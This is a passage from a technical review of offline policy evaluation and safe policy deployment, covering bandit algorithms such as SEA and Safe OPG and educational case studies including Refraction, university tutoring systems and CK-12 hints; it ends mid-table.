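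Offline estimates may be better at comparing policies than their individual errors suggest. Konishi and Ushiku (2026), both at the Japanese company Hakuhodo DY, show in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that a live test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than offline evaluation does. They argue that this happens because offline estimates for different policies use the same records. If those records happen to include unusually eager visitors, both estimates rise and the comparison between them changes little. In a live test, each policy has its own visitors, so one policy may get more eager visitors than the other by chance.

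The difference between two estimates with standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$ has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With a correlation of 0.9, offline estimates could be about three times as noisy as live ones and still give an equally precise comparison. This helps only when the estimates are correlated, which is most likely if the policies often make the same choices.

### SEA: switching when the bounds allow it

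At MSN and Facebook, people decided whether to switch to a new policy. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, propose an algorithm that makes this decision itself. SEA, the Safe Exploration Algorithm, starts with the existing policy in use and trains a new one on its records. After every interaction, it computes a lower bound for the new policy and an upper bound for the policy in use, both from Maurer and Pontil's inequality. It switches as soon as

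$$\text{lower bound (new policy)}\;\ge\;\text{upper bound (policy in use)}.$$

The new policy then starts producing records of its own, which may include actions that the old one rarely took, and training continues.

Like SPIN, SEA allows for uncertainty about the policy in use, but its rule is stricter than necessary. Both estimates come from the same records, so a bound on their difference could use the correlation that Konishi and Ushiku describe.

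Jagerman and colleagues state that, with $\delta=0.05$ for each bound, SEA has at least a 90% chance of not deploying a worse policy at any given time. But SEA checks the bounds after every interaction, up to ten million times in the experiments, and the guarantee doesn't cover all the checks together. Covering a million checks with the union bound would take almost five times as much data for bounds of the same width.

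SEA also trains the new policy on the same records it uses for the bounds, but the inequality assumes the policy does not depend on those records. The proof therefore doesn't fully establish the 90% figure, even for a single check.

Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA on three classification datasets with about 7,000 to 16,000 training examples each and on three search datasets with 10,000 to 36,000 queries. No live users took part. In the search experiments, a program simulated clicks from relevance labels and added different amounts of noise. The starting policies were deliberately weak, and the search policy was trained on only 0.1% of the training data.

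SEA made no unsafe switches in any experiment, but neither did a version without bounds. That version switched whenever the new policy's point estimate was at least as high as the old one's, and it often learned faster. The table shows the average gain in quality per query over the starting policy during ten million simulated queries. Quality ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how well the policy orders the top ten results. The last column is for an algorithm that tries new rankings from the start without a safety check.

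| Search dataset and clicks | SEA | Without bounds | No safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, accurate clicks | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| Microsoft, moderately noisy clicks | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Microsoft, nearly random clicks | 0 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Istella, nearly random clicks | 0 | 0 | −0.014 |

When clicks were nearly random, SEA kept the starting policy, which avoided a loss on the Istella data but missed a much larger gain on the Microsoft data. The version without bounds made the same choice in both cases, so the experiments offer little evidence that the bounds prevented harm. The starting policies were so weak that most trained policies were probably better, which left few chances for a point estimate to lead to a bad policy being approved. A mature production system would be a harder test because its starting policy would be stronger.

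### New items with no recorded data

Shops and music services may want to recommend new products or songs before their records contain any responses to them. The logging policy's probability of recommending a new item is zero, so calculating the importance weight would require dividing by zero. In practice, the item never appears in the logged data, so the estimate leaves out any reward it would earn.

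Suppose a shop's current policy gets a click on 5% of visits. A candidate policy behaves the same way on 90% of visits, but on the other 10% it shows a new product that the current policy never shows. If visitors click on the new product 20% of the time, the candidate's true click rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Plain importance weighting gives 4.5%, because it counts no clicks for the new product. Weighted importance sampling gives 5%, which amounts to assuming that visitors click on the new product at the same rate as on the others. If nobody clicked on the new product, the true rate would be 4.5%, but neither estimate would change.

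A lower bound from plain weighting would still be valid, but this candidate would fail the deployment test no matter how much data the shop collected with the old policy.

The alternative is to predict the response to a new item from features such as its genre. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, use such predictions to train a policy but not to certify it. Their method, Safe OPG (Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient), splits the records in half. On the first half, it looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

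$$\hat V(\pi)+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\ln\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

Here $\hat V$ is the value that the model predicts. The second part favours recorded actions that earned a reward, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. On the second half, Safe OPG computes the exact capped bound $L$ and compares it with a safety limit $C$. It then adjusts $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{\lambda-\eta\,(L-C),\,0\},$$

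where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the bound is below the limit, $\lambda$ rises and the policy stays closer to successful recorded choices. If the bound is above the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the policy has more freedom. Kiyohara and colleagues set the limit at 95% of the logging policy's value, so a policy that performs up to 5% worse still counts as safe.

The split is meant to keep the policy independent of the data used to compute the bound, but it only partly does so. The second half of the records influences $\lambda$ at each of 10,000 training steps, and $\lambda$ influences the policy. Safe OPG then returns the last policy without testing it on fresh data. A final test on a third set of records would restore the exact guarantee.

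The first experiment used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to build a simulator with 800 existing films and 200 new ones. Kiyohara and colleagues generated 500,000 records with each of seven logging policies and repeated the experiment 30 times. The table shows the average change in value relative to three of these policies, with the number of runs below the safety limit in brackets. The conservative model lowers its predictions for actions on which it has little data.

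| Logging policy's value, as a share of the best possible | Model predictions alone | Conservative model | Safe OPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | +41.5% (0 of 30) | −1.1% (1 of 30) | +3.7% (0 of 30) |
| 82% | +2.1% (2 of 30) | +0.9% (6 of 30) | +1.1% (0 of 30) |
| 94% | −18.7% (30 of 30) | −0.1% (3 of 30) | −1.8% (0 of 30) |

Safe OPG never fell below the limit in 210 runs across all seven logging policies. Training on the model's predictions alone fell below it 83 times, mostly when the logging policy was good. A good policy shows films mainly to people who like them, and the model then overestimates how well new films will do.

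Caution limited the gains when the logging policy was poor. In the first row of the table, Safe OPG gained 3.7%, while the unrestricted method gained 41.5%. Safe OPG also recommended few new films. New films made up more than a tenth of its recommendations in only 30 of the 210 runs, and 28 of those 30 runs had the same logging policy.

Kiyohara and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of training a policy freely and then checking it with a point estimate. They used 50,000 separate records and approved a policy if its estimate exceeded the logging policy's value. In each cell, the first result is for policies trained with the ordinary model and the second is for those trained with the conservative one.

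| Point estimate used for the check | Worse policies approved | Better policies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 10%, 32% | 78%, 42% |
| Direct method | 100%, 100% | 0%, 4% |
| Doubly robust | 72%, 47% | 19%, 21% |

The direct method approved every bad policy because it relies on the same kind of predictions that had misled training. The doubly robust estimator did little better because it has no records of new items with which to correct the model, so its estimates for those items also consist of predictions alone. Horizon uses both estimators, among others, but its notification policies chose only between sending and dropping, and both actions could appear in the records.

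Kiyohara and colleagues propose DEPSUE, a version of Safe OPG that updates the policy a few times during deployment to show more new items. If the first policies do better than the limit, later ones may use the surplus to try more new items. The requirement applies to the average value so far, so a later policy's own value may fall below the limit.

They compared both methods with a simpler rule in an experiment on Wikipedia articles, where the policy assigns each article one of 10,000 labels, 2,000 of them new. The simpler rule follows the old policy 95% of the time and picks a new label at random the other 5%. Each cell shows the average change in value and the share of new labels.

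| Logging policy | 5% random new labels | Safe OPG | DEPSUE, five deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | −0.8%, 5.0% | +9.4%, 9.1% | +3.2%, 10.8% |
| Medium | −1.6%, 5.0% | +9.9%, 3.2% | +1.0%, 6.7% |
| Nearly optimal | −2.2%, 5.0% | +3.8%, 1.1% | −3.2%, 2.4% |

Safe OPG and the simple rule stayed above the safety limit in all 30 runs with each logging policy. DEPSUE fell below it in two of the 30 runs with the nearly optimal logging policy, although the paper's text describes its safety record as perfect. Repeated deployment increased the share of new labels in every row but eliminated most or all of the gain in value.

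The simple rule meets this limit without a confidence bound because rewards cannot be negative, so following the old policy 95% of the time preserves at least 95% of its value. The rule also gives every new item a known, positive probability of being chosen, as the Decision Service does with its random choices. Ordinary importance weighting can then evaluate the new items. But with 2,000 of them, each has a probability of only 0.0025% per decision and a weight of 40,000, so the company would need very many records or a shorter list of new items.

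## Choosing lessons in the fractions game Refraction

Random choice can also produce clean records in education, provided no option harms students much. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used records of randomly ordered lessons to choose a new policy for Refraction, an online game about fractions. They chose it by an unbiased point estimate rather than a lower confidence bound, so it did not have to pass a test before deployment. They then tested it live with real students against three other policies, so readers can check how far the offline choice could be trusted. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on confidence intervals for off-policy evaluation, cites the study as its example from education.

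### The game and its records

The Center for Game Science at the University of Washington developed Refraction, and more than 500,000 people have played it. Players split laser beams so that each spaceship receives the right amount of power, which takes spatial reasoning as well as arithmetic. Many online players quit early, and Mandel and colleagues hoped to keep more of them by changing the order of the lessons.

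The game starts with two introductory levels and ends with a test level. In between, it teaches concepts such as splitting a beam into halves or making ninths, each through a set of two to four levels. A policy chooses six of the seven concepts, one at a time and without repeats, so every student misses one. An advanced concept cannot come before the tutorial for the skill it needs. These rules allow 560 fixed orders, but a policy can also adapt the order to each student.

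The researchers calculated 180 features of how a student played each level, including the number of moves, the time taken and the shape of the student's search through possible board positions. Students could replay any of 25 levels between choices, so there were 4,500 features at each choice.

A student earns a reward of 1 for each completed concept after the first, without discounting. The last concept counts only if the student also completes the test level, so the highest possible return is 5. The researchers gave no reward for the first concept because many players quit at that stage for reasons unrelated to the lessons, such as disliking this kind of game.

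The records came from BrainPOP, an educational website for schoolchildren. For about six weeks, the game picked each concept uniformly at random from those allowed, so the logging probabilities were known exactly and the records covered every order that a candidate policy might use. In that time, 11,300 players reached the first choice.

### Weighting six decisions

Mandel and colleagues used per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point. Write $h_{i,j}$ for everything recorded about student $i$ before choice $j$, and $r_{i,t}$ for the reward from the concept picked at choice $t$. With $n$ students, the estimate is

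$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{6}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_c(a_{i,j}\mid h_{i,j})}{\pi_l(a_{i,j}\mid h_{i,j})}\right)r_{i,t}.$$

If the candidate policy always picks the same concept in a given situation, each matching choice multiplies a student's weight by the number of concepts that were allowed, and the first mismatch sets the weight to zero.

A fixed order has, on average, a 1 in 560 chance of arising at random. If nobody quit, about 20 of the 11,300 players would follow a typical order to the end. But with three concepts allowed at each of the first two choices, about 1,260 players would match both, and all of them would help to estimate the reward for the second concept.

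This works with only six decisions. Twenty decisions with two options each, as on the Adobe simulator, allow more than a million sequences, so 11,300 random records would probably contain no complete match for a given sequence.

Weighted importance sampling would have made the estimates less variable, but Mandel and colleagues rejected it because its bias is a drawback when mistakes have serious consequences.

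### Validation over successive time periods

The usual random split into training and test sets does not account for changes over time in which students visit a website. During a school holiday, for example, only some students play, and they play at home. A random split puts holiday players in both sets, so the test cannot reveal that a policy works only for them.

Mandel and colleagues instead divided the six weeks into five successive periods. They trained a policy on four periods, estimated its value on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each period once. A method scores well only if its policies work in periods it was not trained on. This is a weaker check than forecasting, because in four of the five rounds the training data include records from after the test period.

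In each period, they also subtracted the random policy's average return from the candidate's estimate. Suppose students under the random policy earn 0.9 in a holiday week and 1.5 in a school week, and a candidate earns 0.2 more in both. The candidate's scores, 1.1 and 1.7, vary so much that it would be hard to tell the candidate from the random policy by those scores alone, but the difference is 0.2 in both weeks. Subtracting also suits the deployment test, which only requires a lower bound on the difference to be above zero.

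### A better fit but a worse policy

The researchers compared 24 ways of producing a policy, along with the random order and an order that the game's designers had planned and playtested. Sixteen of the 24 used a hidden Markov model, in which each student is in one of a few unobserved states. The state influences how the student plays and may change after each concept. A planning algorithm then uses the model to pick concepts.

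The 4,500 features would be far too many for such a model to explain. In the most successful version, a neural network learned to predict how soon a student would quit. The researchers then reduced the network's 100 internal signals to two features with principal component analysis, which summarises many variables in a few.

They tried this version with 5, 10, 15 and 20 hidden states. On the held-out periods, the models with 15 and 20 states fitted students' behaviour better than the one with 10. But the estimated return of the resulting policies peaked sharply at 10 states. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this, because the larger models fitted the held-out data better.

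Mandel and colleagues explain that a model can score well on fit by predicting everything it observes, whether or not those predictions help with decisions. They compare this to a tea-making robot that models the exact temperature of cool water when it only needs to detect whether the water has boiled. Brunskill (2021), in *Batch / Offline RL*, a set of course slides by one of the paper's co-authors, attributes the result to misspecification, meaning that the model's assumptions are wrong. For instance, the Refraction model assumed that a student in a given state plays the same way whichever concept comes up. A planner that relies on a false assumption can make poor choices even when the model fits well.

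However, the peak at 10 states comes from noisy importance-weighted estimates, so chance may account for part of the difference between models. Only a 10-state policy was later used on students, so nobody knows how the larger models' policies would have done.

Training policies to maximise the importance-weighted estimate directly also worked badly. The researchers searched all 560 fixed orders for the highest estimate, but the orders they selected did worse on held-out periods than a fixed order made from the best adaptive policy's most common choices. With so few records per order, luck probably had a large effect on which estimate was highest.

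### The live test

For the live test, the researchers picked the method with the best offline score, the 10-state model with two features. This method had produced a different policy in each of the five rounds, and they chose the one that beat the random policy by the largest margin on its own test period. They compared this adaptive policy with the fixed order derived from it, the designers' order and the random policy. All four ran at the same time, and the test stopped once each had 500 players.

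Students with the adaptive policy completed an average of 0.38 more concepts after the first than students with the random policy, a gain of 32%. This implies averages of about 1.6 and 1.2 concepts, respectively. Mandel and colleagues describe the difference as roughly one extra level per player.

They tested significance with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares players' ranks instead of their averages. The last column below gives the results as the chance that a player with the policy did better than a player with the random order, counting ties as half.

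| Policy | Offline result | Live result against the random policy | p-value | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Best of all | 32% higher | 0.002 | 55% |
| Best fixed order | Best of the fixed orders | No significant difference | 0.112 | 53% |
| Designers' order | Worse than random | Slightly lower, not significant | 0.389 | 49% |

The adaptive policy also beat the designers' order (p < 0.0001). This matters more in practice than the comparison with random lessons, because the designers' order was the game's standard one. The offline evaluation correctly identified the best policy and also suggested beforehand that the designers' order might be no better than random lessons.

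The test doesn't establish that the improvement came from adapting to each student. The adaptive policy was significantly better than random and the fixed order was not, but the paper reports no direct comparison between the adaptive policy and the fixed order. The adaptive policy was also simple, splitting players roughly equally between two fixed orders based on how they played the introduction. Those who did well seem to have started with halves, and those who did badly with a spatial concept that involves no mathematics.

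### The predicted gain and a lower bound

All four live averages fell within the 95% intervals from the offline evaluation. Mandel and colleagues call this unsurprising because their estimator is unbiased, but it is unbiased only for a policy fixed in advance, and they had chosen this policy for its high score. Wide intervals are also more likely to contain the live averages even when the offline estimates are inaccurate.

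The paper shows the offline scores and intervals only in a chart, on a scale from −0.4 to 0.8 concepts, so the observed gain of 0.38 can't be compared with an exact prediction. Mandel (2017) adds in his doctoral dissertation, *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning*, that the intervals came from Excel's Confidence function, which gives a margin of $1.96\,s/\sqrt5$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five periods' scores. The multiplier 1.96 is too small for five values; Student's distribution gives 2.78. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the intervals in the chart contain the true value about 88% of the time instead of 95%.

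For a deployment test against the random policy, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the gain is

$$\bar d-2.13\,\frac{s}{\sqrt5},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference from the random policy over the five periods. If $\bar d$ equalled the live gain of 0.38, this bound would be above zero only if $s$ was below about 0.40.

The design of the experiment gives a rough idea of $s$. Suppose that:

- each period has a fifth of the players, or 2,260;
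- a matching student's weight is 9 after two choices and then 27, 93, 280 and 560 after each further choice, which is consistent with the 560 possible orders;
- the candidate's true average is 1.57, and 70% of students who complete one concept also complete the next.

The weighted returns then have a standard deviation of about 19, so $s$ is about 19/√2,260, or 0.40. The lower bound is 0.38 − 2.13 × 0.40/√5, which is almost zero. If 60% of students complete the next concept, the bound is about 0.06, and if 80% do, it is about −0.05. Real differences between the periods would lower the bound further. The method would therefore have had at best about an even chance of passing.

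That bound applies to the average of five policies, but only one of them went live. The only unused records for that policy were the 2,260 from its own test period, where the standard error would again be about 0.40. The policy would pass a test on these records alone only if its estimated gain were above 1.645 × 0.40, or 0.66.

The adaptive policy might well have had a high enough estimate, because it was the best of five. If all five policies had a true gain of 0.38, the highest of their five estimates would average about 0.84. But allowing for this choice means testing each policy at a 1% error rate, which raises the required estimate to 2.33 × 0.40, or 0.93. By this calculation, the adaptive policy would probably have failed the deployment test, and the game would have kept its old order even though the new policy was much better.

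The difficulty was mainly a shortage of relevant data. Under the same assumptions, the 11,300 records gave about as much information on the adaptive policy as trying it on 100 students would have. In the live test, 500 students got the adaptive policy, and the 95% interval for its gain would be roughly 0.16 to 0.60 concepts, which is wide but above zero.

In the offline search, Mandel and colleagues also reused the same records, designing new methods after seeing how earlier ones scored on them. The bound does not account for this reuse. The live test used new players, so this selection could not inflate its result. Here the point estimate was good enough to find a policy worth trying, and trying it carried little risk because a poor lesson order does a player little harm.

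### What the reward measured

The 32% gain is in concepts completed, and the study did not measure how much players learned about fractions. Mandel and colleagues counted completed concepts because players can quit at any time, which makes a final test impractical. They argue that students have to stay engaged to learn, and that completing a set of levels takes some mastery of the concept.

They also acknowledge that players can eventually get through most levels by trial and error. This is another reason the first concept earns no reward, but players can get through later concepts the same way. A policy could raise the return by putting easier or more entertaining levels first, even if students understood fractions no better. The spatial concept earns as much as any other, although it contains no mathematics.

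Mandel's dissertation describes the result as an improvement of over 30% in "our measure of student achievement". The live test supports this claim only if achievement means progressing further through the game. Importance weighting estimates whatever reward is in the records, so even a very tight lower bound would have applied only to concepts completed.

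## Tutoring systems whose policies reached students

In Refraction, the policy with the best offline score also did best with real students. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017), however, describes a tutoring program for fractions whose new teaching policy looked better than the old one in simulations but did not do better with students.

Such simulations start with a student model, a program that predicts how a student's knowledge changes after each exercise. Researchers fit the model to past records, use it to design a policy, and try the policy on simulated students. This gives steady estimates from few records. But if researchers use the same model to design and evaluate the policy, the model's errors bias the estimate in the policy's favour. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that students learn as much from ten similar exercises in a row as from a mixture.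 A policy that gives ten in a row will then do well in the simulation, because the simulated students learn as the model predicts.

The paper's remedy is to test each policy under several student models and arrange the results in a matrix. In this invented example, the numbers are average test scores:

| | Model that designed the new policy | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
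| Current policy | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

The new policy does three points better under its own model but slightly worse under the other two. A researcher using the matrix would prefer it only if it did better in every column. The paper's other case study applies the matrix to a concept-learning task from earlier research and identifies a policy that may well help.

The matrix doesn't give a probability of error, and a bad policy could still score best in every column if all the models share a false assumption. Mandel and colleagues avoided the second problem in Refraction by scoring policies with importance weights, which don't require a student model.

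### How importance weighting can favour the worse policy

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) show in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* that choosing the policy with the higher importance-weighted estimate can select the worse of two policies more than half the time. They call this unfair selection, but the term doesn't refer to how a policy treats different students.

An example adapted from theirs shows how this happens. Suppose a tutor gives a worked example to one student in 200, at random, and a drill to everyone else. A drill always raises a student's score by 0.2 points, and a worked example raises it by 1 point. The current policy therefore raises scores by an average of 0.995 × 0.2 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.204 points per student. The candidate policy gives everyone a worked example, so it raises each score by 1 point.

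With records of 100 students, there is a 61% chance (0.995 to the power 100) that none of them saw a worked example. Every weight is then zero, so the candidate's estimate is zero and the estimator picks the worse policy. If exactly one student saw a worked example, that student's weight is 200 and the candidate's estimate is 200 × 1 / 100 = 2 points, twice the true value. The estimator is unbiased, because its estimates average exactly 1 point over many repetitions, but it picks the worse policy 61% of the time. Trying each policy on a single student would almost always identify the better one.

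A deployment test would nearly always keep the current policy here, because one or two heavily weighted students cannot raise the lower bound above 0.204.

Two candidate policies can be equally far from the logging policy and still be hard to compare. In another of the paper's examples, a simulated learner moves along a chain of ten positions for 200 steps. Each step left earns 1 point and returns the learner to the start. Steps right earn nothing until the learner reaches the last position, where each further step right earns 10 points. A candidate that goes left 99% of the time earns about 198 points, while one that goes right 99% of the time earns about 1,730.

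The logging policy chose left or right with equal probability. With 1,000 recorded trajectories, plain importance weighting gave the worse candidate the higher estimate about 60% of the time. Weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time.

None of the recorded trajectories resembles either candidate. Among 1,000 random trajectories, the one with the most left steps typically has about 123 left steps and earns about 123 points. The one with the most right steps rarely stays at the end of the chain for long and earns only about 90 points. Weighted importance sampling relies almost entirely on these two trajectories. Something similar could happen in teaching if easy exercises bring quick rewards and harder ones bring rewards later.

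Trajectory length can also distort the choice of policy. A product of many weights is usually tiny, so short trajectories tend to have larger weights than long ones. Doroudi and colleagues demonstrate this with trajectories that are equally likely to have 2 or 80 steps. One candidate policy earns its reward mainly in the short trajectories, and the other mainly in the long ones. Their true values are about 1.4 and 39.6, but the median estimates from weighted importance sampling were 1.98 and 0.02. In a tutor that students can leave at any time, this bias could favour a policy that leads them to quit early.

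The paper offers two remedies. The first selects policy 1 over policy 2 only if the gap between their estimates is large enough:

$$\hat V_1-\hat V_2>(w_1R_1+w_2R_2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the largest possible weights under the two policies, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the largest possible returns. If neither policy beats the other by this margin, the algorithm outputs "No Fair Comparison". The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and Doroudi and colleagues expect it to be too wide in many cases.

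Their second remedy makes a separate estimate for each trajectory length and then combines them. It has no guarantee, but it picked the better policy in nearly all the simulations where length did not depend on the policy. When one policy kept learners five times as long as the other, the method still usually picked the worse policy if the two were close in value.

### Three programmes with real students

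Three research programmes went on to try learned policies on students, but none used a lower confidence bound to decide which policy students received.

| Programme | Students in the records | Decisions per student | How researchers chose the policy | Students in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story-based maths tutor | 269 | One per message to the guide | Highest average from weighted importance sampling | 35 |
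| University probability tutor | 1,148 | 12 problems | Highest importance-weighted estimate in each group of students, though chance decided who got which policy | 140 |
| CK-12 science courses | About 1 million | About 24, each treated separately | Best average outcome for each question | About 68,000 |

### A maths tutor tried on a second group

The smallest of the three used a story to teach the concept of volume to children aged about 9 to 12. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023), the children could write to an on-screen guide. After each message, the policy chose a direct hint, a guiding prompt, general encouragement or a smiley face. The reward was mainly the child's improvement on an eight-question test, with a penalty for quitting and small adjustments for the number of hints and for replies the child marked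 as helpful.

In the first study, 269 children used the story and guide, while 70 did the same maths task without either. The policy kept learning during the study, changing after every ten children, and had not stabilised by the end. The researchers then used the records from this study to choose a fixed policy for a second one.

The researchers compared 108 combinations of training settings. For each one, they trained a policy on data from a random half of the children, estimated its value on the other half with weighted importance sampling, and repeated this for ten random splits. A policy that imitated the average behaviour of the changing policy had the highest estimated value. They had no separate records to test it on, so the estimate is probably too high.

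The table shows average improvements on the test, in points. The intervals in the last column follow from the published averages and standard deviations.

| | With story and guide | Control | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 0.84 (258 children) | 0.44 (68 children) | 0.40 (0.02 to 0.78) |
| Second study | 0.70 (17 children) | −0.22 (18 children) | 0.92 (−0.5 to 2.3) |

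The first interval barely excludes zero, and Ruan and colleagues' own rank test found no significant difference in either study. They put more emphasis on the children who scored 0 to 2 on the first test. With the guide, these children improved by an average of 2.0 points in the first study and 2.3 in the second. Their advantage over the control group in the second study was significant only before correcting for multiple comparisons. That comparison included seven children with the guide and about five without.

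The second study also doesn't show whether the offline estimates identified the better policy. The imitating policy was predicted to outperform the changing one, but the live test compared the imitating policy with having no guide. Children with the story and guide also spent much longer on the task, an average of about 33 minutes compared with 9 for the other children.

The children in the second study also differed from those in the first. They came from areas with lower household incomes, and 41% of those with the guide had low first scores, compared with 16% in the first study. A different mix of children can by itself change a policy's value. In the first study, children with low scores gained 2.0 points and the others gained about 0.6. With the second study's mix, the same gains would average 1.2 points instead of 0.84. The actual average was 0.70, but with only 17 children, the shortfall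 could easily be due to chance. A lower bound from the first study would have applied only to a population with the same mix.

### Choosing policies for a new university class

Ge Gao, Min Chi and colleagues worked with a tutor for a probability course at North Carolina State University. For each of 12 problems, the tutor decides whether the student solves it alone, studies a worked solution or solves it together with the tutor. The return is a normalised learning gain,

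$$\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\sqrt{1-\text{score before}}},$$

with exam scores between 0 and 1. The published gains are evidently multiplied by 100.

*Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) describes an attempt to pick a policy for each new student using only the student's first interactions with the tutor. Gao, Yang and colleagues had records of 1,148 earlier students whose tutor had chosen among the three formats at random. The options were the old policy and three learned ones that had passed an independent check by experts. *Get a Head Start* (Gao, Yang and Chi, 2024) reports the same experiment with nearly the same method.

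The method sorts past students into four groups by their early behaviour. For each group and policy, it estimates the gain over the old policy as the average of

$$(w_i-1)R_i,$$

where $w_i$ is student $i$'s importance weight and $R_i$ is the student's return. It then picks the policy with the highest estimate in each group. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and limit its variance in terms of the effective sample size, but they do not turn this into a lower confidence bound.

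A bound would have been very loose because, as in Refraction, few past students had received the same choices that a candidate with fixed choices would make. If the old policy chose each of the three formats equally often, each fixed choice would cut the number of matching students by two-thirds.

| Problems on which the candidate makes a fixed choice | Weight of a matching student | Expected matches among 1,148 students | Expected matches among 24 students |
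|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 383 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 128 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 43 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 729 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

The last column is for the smallest of the four groups, which had 24 past students. So five years of classes could support a useful bound for a policy that changes one or two problems. But one of the learned policies made a choice on every problem. If those choices were fixed, probably no past student had followed the same sequence.

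To make up for the shortage, the researchers trained a neural network on each group's records and used it to generate artificial trajectories. These can include sequences that no student followed, but only by assuming that the patterns in the real records extend to those sequences. The estimate therefore still depends on a student model, and the proof that it is unbiased applies only to estimates made from real records.

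In the new semester, the tutor assigned each student one of the four policies at random, for fairness, rather than by the selection method. Gao and colleagues evaluated the method by averaging the gains of students who happened to get the policy it would have picked. Random assignment makes this comparison sound, though it includes few students. The 95% intervals below are as published.

| Group | Students in the new class | Gain with the method's choice | Gain with the best standard methods' choice |
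|---|---|---|---|
| First high-performing group | 30 | 17.7 (−1.7 to 37.1) | Same policy |
| Second high-performing group | 92 | 13.6 (−5.2 to 32.4) | Same policy |
| Students who rushed | 12 | 24.0 (10.2 to 37.7), from 4 students | −11.7 (−18.1 to −5.3), from 4 students |
| Students who overused hints | 6 | 31.7 (10.1 to 53.3), from 2 students | −19.9 (−72.1 to 32.4), from 3 students |

Gao and colleagues report that their method improved learning gains by 208% over the old policy and by 136% over the best results of the standard methods. But for 122 of the 140 students, their method and the best standard methods picked the same policy. The 136% improvement therefore depends on six students who received one policy and seven who received another.

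The interval for the last group is also much too narrow. For a sample of two, the multiplier from Student's t-distribution is 12.7, not 1.96. With the standard deviation of 11 given in *Get a Head Start*, the interval would run from about −67 to 131, although no student can score above 100. The result for the students who rushed is more reliable, because their interval would still be roughly 13 to 35 with the right multiplier for four students.

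The experiment also shows that judging an estimator only by its accuracy on the policy it picks can mislead, because the estimator may misrank that policy against the others. The new method's estimates missed the true gains of its chosen policies by about 3 points. The best standard estimator had an error of the same size when it also used artificial trajectories, but it picked a worse policy.

Past students gained only 0.9 on average under the old policy. Students in the new class gained about 16 on average under the selected policies, so an improvement of 208% implies a gain of about 5 under the old one. If that figure comes from students who used the old policy in the new semester, they gained several times as much as earlier classes did under the same policy. Gao and colleagues ran the old policy alongside the new ones, which makes the comparison fair.

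### Choosing hints for a million students

The CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit, offers free online science courses to school students. If a student's first answer to a practice question is wrong, the system shows either a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, some definitions or nothing, then asks for a second attempt. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) investigates which of these options works best for each question.

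The system chose help uniformly at random for four to five months in each of six courses, making 23.8 million choices, about three per practice session. The researchers treated each choice as a separate decision, so they did not have to multiply importance weights across choices. Their policies gave the same help to every student who got a given question wrong. The estimated value of a hint is therefore the average outcome of the students who saw it, as in Yahoo's replay method.

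One biology question shows how much the records could reveal. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| Help shown | Records | Correct on second attempt | Completed the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 872 | 31.3% ± 3.1 | 92.5% ± 1.7 |
| First hint | 986 | 69.3% ± 2.9 | 93.4% ± 1.5 |
| Second hint | 940 | 25.5% ± 2.8 | 92.0% ± 1.7 |
| Lesson paragraph | 940 | 77.4% ± 2.7 | 93.5% ± 1.6 |
| Definitions | 936 | 25.9% ± 2.8 | 92.9% ± 1.6 |

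About 900 records for each kind of help are enough to compare second attempts, but too few to tell which kind makes students more likely to complete the session, because a single piece of help affects completion only slightly. Across the six courses, Schmucker and colleagues found significant differences in second attempts for 70.5% of questions but in session completion for only 10.9%, and about 5% would appear significant by chance alone.

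They used a reward that combined second attempts with a measure of ability over the whole session, with the ability measure counting for 60%. For many questions this reward was too noisy to optimise directly, so their algorithm used the help with the best combined reward only if a t-test found it significantly better than the help with the best second attempts. This is somewhat like a deployment test for each question, except that it compares two new options with each other and uses the same records from which they were chosen.

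The researchers evaluated the policies by cross-validation, training on 80% of the sessions and testing on the rest. In biology, they estimated that the learned policy would raise correct second attempts from 55.1% to 66.4%. They published 95% intervals but didn't describe a rule requiring a lower bound to beat the baseline.

The policy would easily have met such a rule for second attempts. The biology evaluation used 3.3 million records with about six options per question, so roughly 560,000 recorded choices matched the learned policy. If the records are independent, the exact capped bound from the Adobe experiments would be only about 0.6 percentage points below the estimate, even on a held-out fifth of the records. In the university tutor, by comparison, a change to a single problem would have had 383 matching students.

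The live test compared the learned policies with random help in more than 166,000 sessions. The table gives the improvements in percentage points, with 95% margins calculated from the published intervals.

| Course | Sessions | Correct second attempts | Completed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
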